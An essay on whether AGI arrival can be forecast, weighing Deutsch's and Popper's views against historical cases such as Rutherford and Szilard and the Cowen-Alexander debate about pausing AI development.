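Popper's argument doesn't rule out every confident denial that something will be invented. Physicists can be confident that nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine, whatever else people discover, because it would violate the conservation of energy. Deutsch can't rule out AGI this way. As Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* explains, he thinks AGI must be possible, because a computer can simulate any physical object and a brain is a physical object. It is also fairly safe to deny that something will be built by a near date, since people need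 time to turn an idea into something that works. But that time could be short for AGI if the missing idea turned out to be a program that runs on computers companies already own.

The claim that present methods will never produce AGI is different, because it is about methods people already have. Someone could know this without predicting any discovery if they had a good theory of what AGI requires and could show that these methods don't meet those requirements. Deutsch thinks nobody yet understands how people create explanations, so it's not clear how he could show this. Even if he is right about present methods, it doesn't follow that AGI is far off. Fallible Pieces concedes that a single bold new idea could be enough.

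### Rutherford's moonshine

The best-known example of an expert dismissing a discovery just before somebody made it is Ernest Rutherford's speech about splitting atoms, given at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, warned people who hoped to get power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine", according to the journal Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street.

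People often say that Szilard had the idea the next day. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, which draws on the historian Richard Rhodes, gives the date as 12 September, the day The Times reported the speech. Szilard gave no exact date in his recollections. He applied for a patent on 12 March 1934, so he had the idea within six months of the speech.

The date of Rutherford's remark is more certain than its wording. In The Times's version, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he called the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". In his biographer A. S. Eve's version, he added that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. In a third version, he spoke only of what people could do with present means and knowledge.

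The differences in wording matter, because Rutherford was right about the means and knowledge available at the time. He was discussing protons from a new accelerator. Nuclei repel protons, so physicists had to put far more energy into the beam than they got back from the few atoms they split. He was wrong only if he said "ever", which includes methods he hadn't thought of. Szilard's chain reaction used neutrons, which nuclei don't repel. Physicists first got one to work on 2 December 1942, a little over nine years after the speech.

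So an expert can be right that a method won't work and still be wrong to infer that the goal is out of reach. Rutherford was right about protons, but that ruled out only one method, and a proof that language models can't create explanations would likewise rule out only one.

Rutherford may not have been a confident sceptic. Backreaction reports the historian John Jenkin's view that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a devastating weapon and wanted to delay it as long as possible. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that he feared people would release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. He had good reason to distrust eminent sceptics. In 1907, around the time of an earlier Leicester meeting, Lord Kelvin doubted that atoms could change into other atoms. A colleague suggested in The Times that Kelvin read the evidence, and Kelvin replied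 that he had read Rutherford's book and remained unconvinced.

We also remember this story because the sceptic was wrong. People rarely retell cases where an expert correctly dismissed an idea, so we can't use the story to estimate how often confident denials fail.

### A nonsensical prediction and its denial

In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani contrasts a reasonable prediction, that the sun will not explode tomorrow, with the prediction that we will have AGI in the next 50 years, which he calls "completely nonsensical". If he means this literally, the prediction that we will not have AGI in the next 50 years is nonsensical too, because the negation of a meaningless sentence is also meaningless.

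He more likely means that nobody has good grounds for the prediction. In that case, anyone who denies the prediction needs grounds too. We have them for the sun, because physicists understand how stars work and know that ours has billions of years of fuel left, but nobody has a comparable theory of how long it takes people to have an idea.

Masrani doesn't assert the denial. He could say that both claims are groundless and that we should rely on neither. But this is hard in practice, because someone who decides not to prepare for AGI acts much as he would if he knew it wasn't coming. Masrani could defend that choice with a rule that people should spend money where they can measure the benefit. But that rule is a separate premise, and if the American government had followed it in 1939, it would have ignored Szilard.

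Masrani also complains that longtermists claim both that science can predict the distant future and that we are clueless about the near future. Some critics of AI forecasts do something similar. The summary of Deutsch's talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* lists the points that AGI is "inevitable", the word Popper most distrusted in Marxists, and that there is "no sign of its being imminent". But if nobody can foresee the missing idea, we shouldn't expect a sign, just as there was presumably no sign of the nuclear chain reaction just before Szilard thought of it.

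Fallible Pieces points out that Deutsch makes hopeful predictions too. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he expects people to cure illness and old age "within the next few lifetimes", and he seems to object most strongly to pessimistic predictions. He could defend his own by saying that no law of physics forbids a cure and that many people want one, but an AI forecaster can say the same about AGI.

In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they don't know when dangerous AI will arrive, but that this is different from knowing it is a long way off. Szilard could not have told the American government in 1939 that the first atomic bomb would be ready to test in six years. Wilbur Wright once thought powered flight was a thousand years away. In October 1903 the New York Times suggested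 it would take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later.

But the same argument also counts against Yudkowsky and Soares. On the same page they write that we *know* smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous. The danger depends partly on whether somebody finds a way to make it safe first, and nobody can know that this won't happen. Their book avoids the problem by limiting the claim to roughly present techniques and understanding, but the sentence on the website has no such limit.

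### Cowen and Alexander

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen used our ignorance of the future to argue that we should go ahead with AI. In his Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he points out that nobody had any real idea what printing would do when it began. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible and also gave the world the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but Cowen would still choose to have printing.

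Cowen thinks people can't foresee the effects of AI any better. His response to predictions of extinction is "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. He adds that people who keep arguing about such scenarios grow more pessimistic, because it's easier to describe destruction than how a complicated world will hold together. He thinks people should eventually reason more like Popper or the economist Friedrich Hayek, who stressed how little any planner can know. He concludes that we should "take the plunge".

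Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, we would have no idea what it was going to do, but we wouldn't take that as a reason to relax. Alexander tried to find a better version of Cowen's argument and rejected three:

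- **No major invention has killed everyone so far, so AI probably won't.** Alexander answers that one could just as well compare AI to a more intelligent species replacing a less intelligent one, as early humans did to their predecessors.
- **Extinction is only one of many possible futures.** We could make the aliens seem as safe as we like, he says, by inventing more harmless stories about them, such as that they want to buy uranium or settle on Venus.
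- **Nobody has proved that AI will kill us, so we should assume it won't.** He compares this to the doctors who told people not to worry about the new coronavirus because there was no evidence that it spread between humans.

Cowen's text comes closest to the version about many futures. Another problem with that version is that extinction is an outcome many scenarios could share, not a specific scenario. If there were a hundred equally likely scenarios and thirty of them ended in extinction, the chance of extinction would be 30 percent, even though each scenario had only a 1 percent chance.

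Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility", and Alexander, whose own estimate is 33 percent, asks whether that means 1 percent or 33 percent. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a similar exchange between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. Fermi dismissed the chain reaction with "Nuts!", then explained that he meant it was a remote possibility. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10 percent, and Rabi answered that 10 percent isn't remote if we may die of it.

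Alexander makes his own mistake when he says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. A person who knew nothing about AI would then give 50 percent to "AI will kill everyone", 50 percent to "AI will make everyone immortal" and 50 percent to "AI will change very little". At most one of these can be true, but the probabilities add up to 150 percent. Alexander didn't get his 33 percent this way. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen* draws a more modest conclusion, that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. This seems right, though it leaves open how far each should move.

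The name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" isn't entirely fair to Cowen, who doesn't argue that our ignorance means AI will be fine. He expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and he answers that we can't stay on the ground. He thinks Americans have lived through an unusual period of national dominance and slow technological change, and that this period is ending anyway. He adds that AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks, that waiting could let China take the lead, and that no international agreement is available. Alexander doesn't answer these points.

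Cowen's points about America, China and other risks make his argument much better, but it no longer depends on our ignorance of the future. To reach his conclusion, he needs to know roughly how AI will affect each of them over the coming decades, yet he also says that no one is good at predicting even the medium-term effects of such a technology.

### Deutsch's reply

Deutsch can say that the symmetry doesn't affect his optimism, because his optimism isn't a forecast. He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that by optimism he means the view that every evil comes from not knowing enough, and that people can use reason and science to learn what they are missing. He thinks people can bring about any physical change that the laws of nature allow, if they know how. This implies that they can solve their problems, but not that they will.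 He told the writer Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that because the future is unpredictable, "there is no guarantee that civilization will survive".

The psychologist Steven Pinker, an admirer of David Deutsch, credits him in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* with a rational basis for expecting progress. To expect progress is to make a forecast. Pinker could support it with the progress of the last few centuries, but he would then be relying on a trend and would have to say what that trend depends on.

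Deutsch argues that if nobody can foresee the worst dangers, nobody can prepare for each of them separately, so we should build a general ability to deal with whatever comes. This requires wealth, fast progress, and institutions that let people find and correct errors. By wealth he means the range of physical changes people can bring about, not money. For example, a society with telescopes and rockets might deflect an unexpected asteroid, which it couldn't do if it had given up new technology for the sake of safety.

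Deutsch applied this to the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He refused to sign. He thought the letter amounted to a demand that nobody make anything whose effects they can't prophesy, and that a pause would give totalitarian governments and organised criminals time to catch up. He also complained that it confused AI with AGI. He expected problems, but thought that after a pause people would face the same ones, only worse, and would have lost six months of benefits, which would eventually include saved lives. He also said nobody can know whether the effects will be that profound.

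Deutsch's first objection seems good. The letter asked that people develop powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive, and printing would have failed that test. But "only worse" is a forecast, and it would be false if researchers learned something important about safety in those six months. Deutsch especially shouldn't claim to know that they wouldn't, since he holds that the growth of knowledge can't be predicted.

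Deutsch also compared the letter to Darwin's decision to delay publishing his theory. He thinks Darwin was right that the effects would be profound and unpredictable, and that they might even endanger civilisation, but wrong to wait. We can say this comfortably because civilisation survived, but if it hadn't, nobody would be around to conclude that Darwin was right to wait.

Deutsch (2015), in *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, debated these questions with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had written in 2003 that civilisation had only about an even chance of surviving the century. In the debate Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics. His pessimism about politics may be a better objection to Deutsch than any claim that some problems are insoluble, because people can know how to solve a problem and still not solve it. For example, measles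 still kills around a hundred thousand people a year, although doctors have been able to vaccinate children against it since the 1960s.

Deutsch can answer that in these cases people lack political knowledge, such as how to run a health service in a war zone or how to persuade frightened parents. This keeps his principle true but makes it less reassuring, since he could say the same after any disaster. He and Rees disagree mainly about whether people will get the knowledge they need in time, and neither can derive an answer from the principle.

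During the debate, Deutsch also predicted that we will merge with machines rather than be taken over by them, according to organism.earth's *David Deutsch*. He said this process began with writing, about six thousand years ago, and that "this will always be true". His reason is that our tools have always changed us. But this extends a six-thousand-year trend indefinitely, and a critical rationalist would object if a pessimist did the same.

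He has a separate reason for not fearing AGI in particular. According to Fallible Pieces, he thinks an AGI would be a person and could revise its aims as people do, so it wouldn't be stuck pursuing a single goal with disastrous results for everyone. He regards controlling its thoughts as slavery, and expects that an enslaved AGI might well revolt. If he is right, some safeguards would cause the danger they are meant to prevent. But people who can revise their aims still commit atrocities. The claim that an AGI *could* become good is again about what is possible, and it leaves open what the AGI would do in the meantime.

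### Caution, speed or neither

Suppose we knew nothing about what AI will do. Going ahead might lead to extinction, but so might stopping, since a pandemic that AI could have helped us survive might kill everyone. A rule to avoid the worst possible outcome wouldn't favour either option, because the worst outcome is the same for both. We would need a further premise to choose between them.

Someone who recommends speed needs a premise about where the danger comes from. Suppose people will be safe after K more discoveries and make s of them a year. Each year there is a chance a that something unrelated to progress, such as an asteroid, destroys civilisation, and each discovery has a chance b of doing so. As long as these chances are small, the total risk is roughly

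aK/s + bK

Doubling the speed halves the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Let K be 100, s be 1 and b be 0.1 percent. If a is also 0.1 percent, doubling the speed lowers the total from about 20 percent to about 15. If a is only 0.01 percent, the total falls from 11 percent to 10.5, but if the extra haste also raises b to 0.11 percent, the total rises to 11.5. (Deutsch expects new problems forever, so he would deny that people will one day be safe.) Going faster is therefore good advice against dangers that would come anyway, but against dangers from new technology it is good advice only if it helps people find defences earlier relative to the dangers, which depends on future discoveries.

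Advocates of a pause can point out that a company can restart its training runs later, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. That is a good reason to wait if people will learn something useful in the meantime and enough rivals wait too. But the first condition depends on the growth of knowledge, and researchers may learn more about controlling AI systems by building them. The second depends on politics. A pause can also do permanent harm if people die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure.

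Szilard wanted both caution and speed in 1939, before he knew whether an atomic bomb would work. He asked other physicists not to publish their results on uranium, and he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the American government to speed up research. Both requests made sense because he thought Germany might build a bomb first, though in the end the German project never came close. He had reached that view by watching Germany, and he couldn't have inferred it from the unpredictability of physics.
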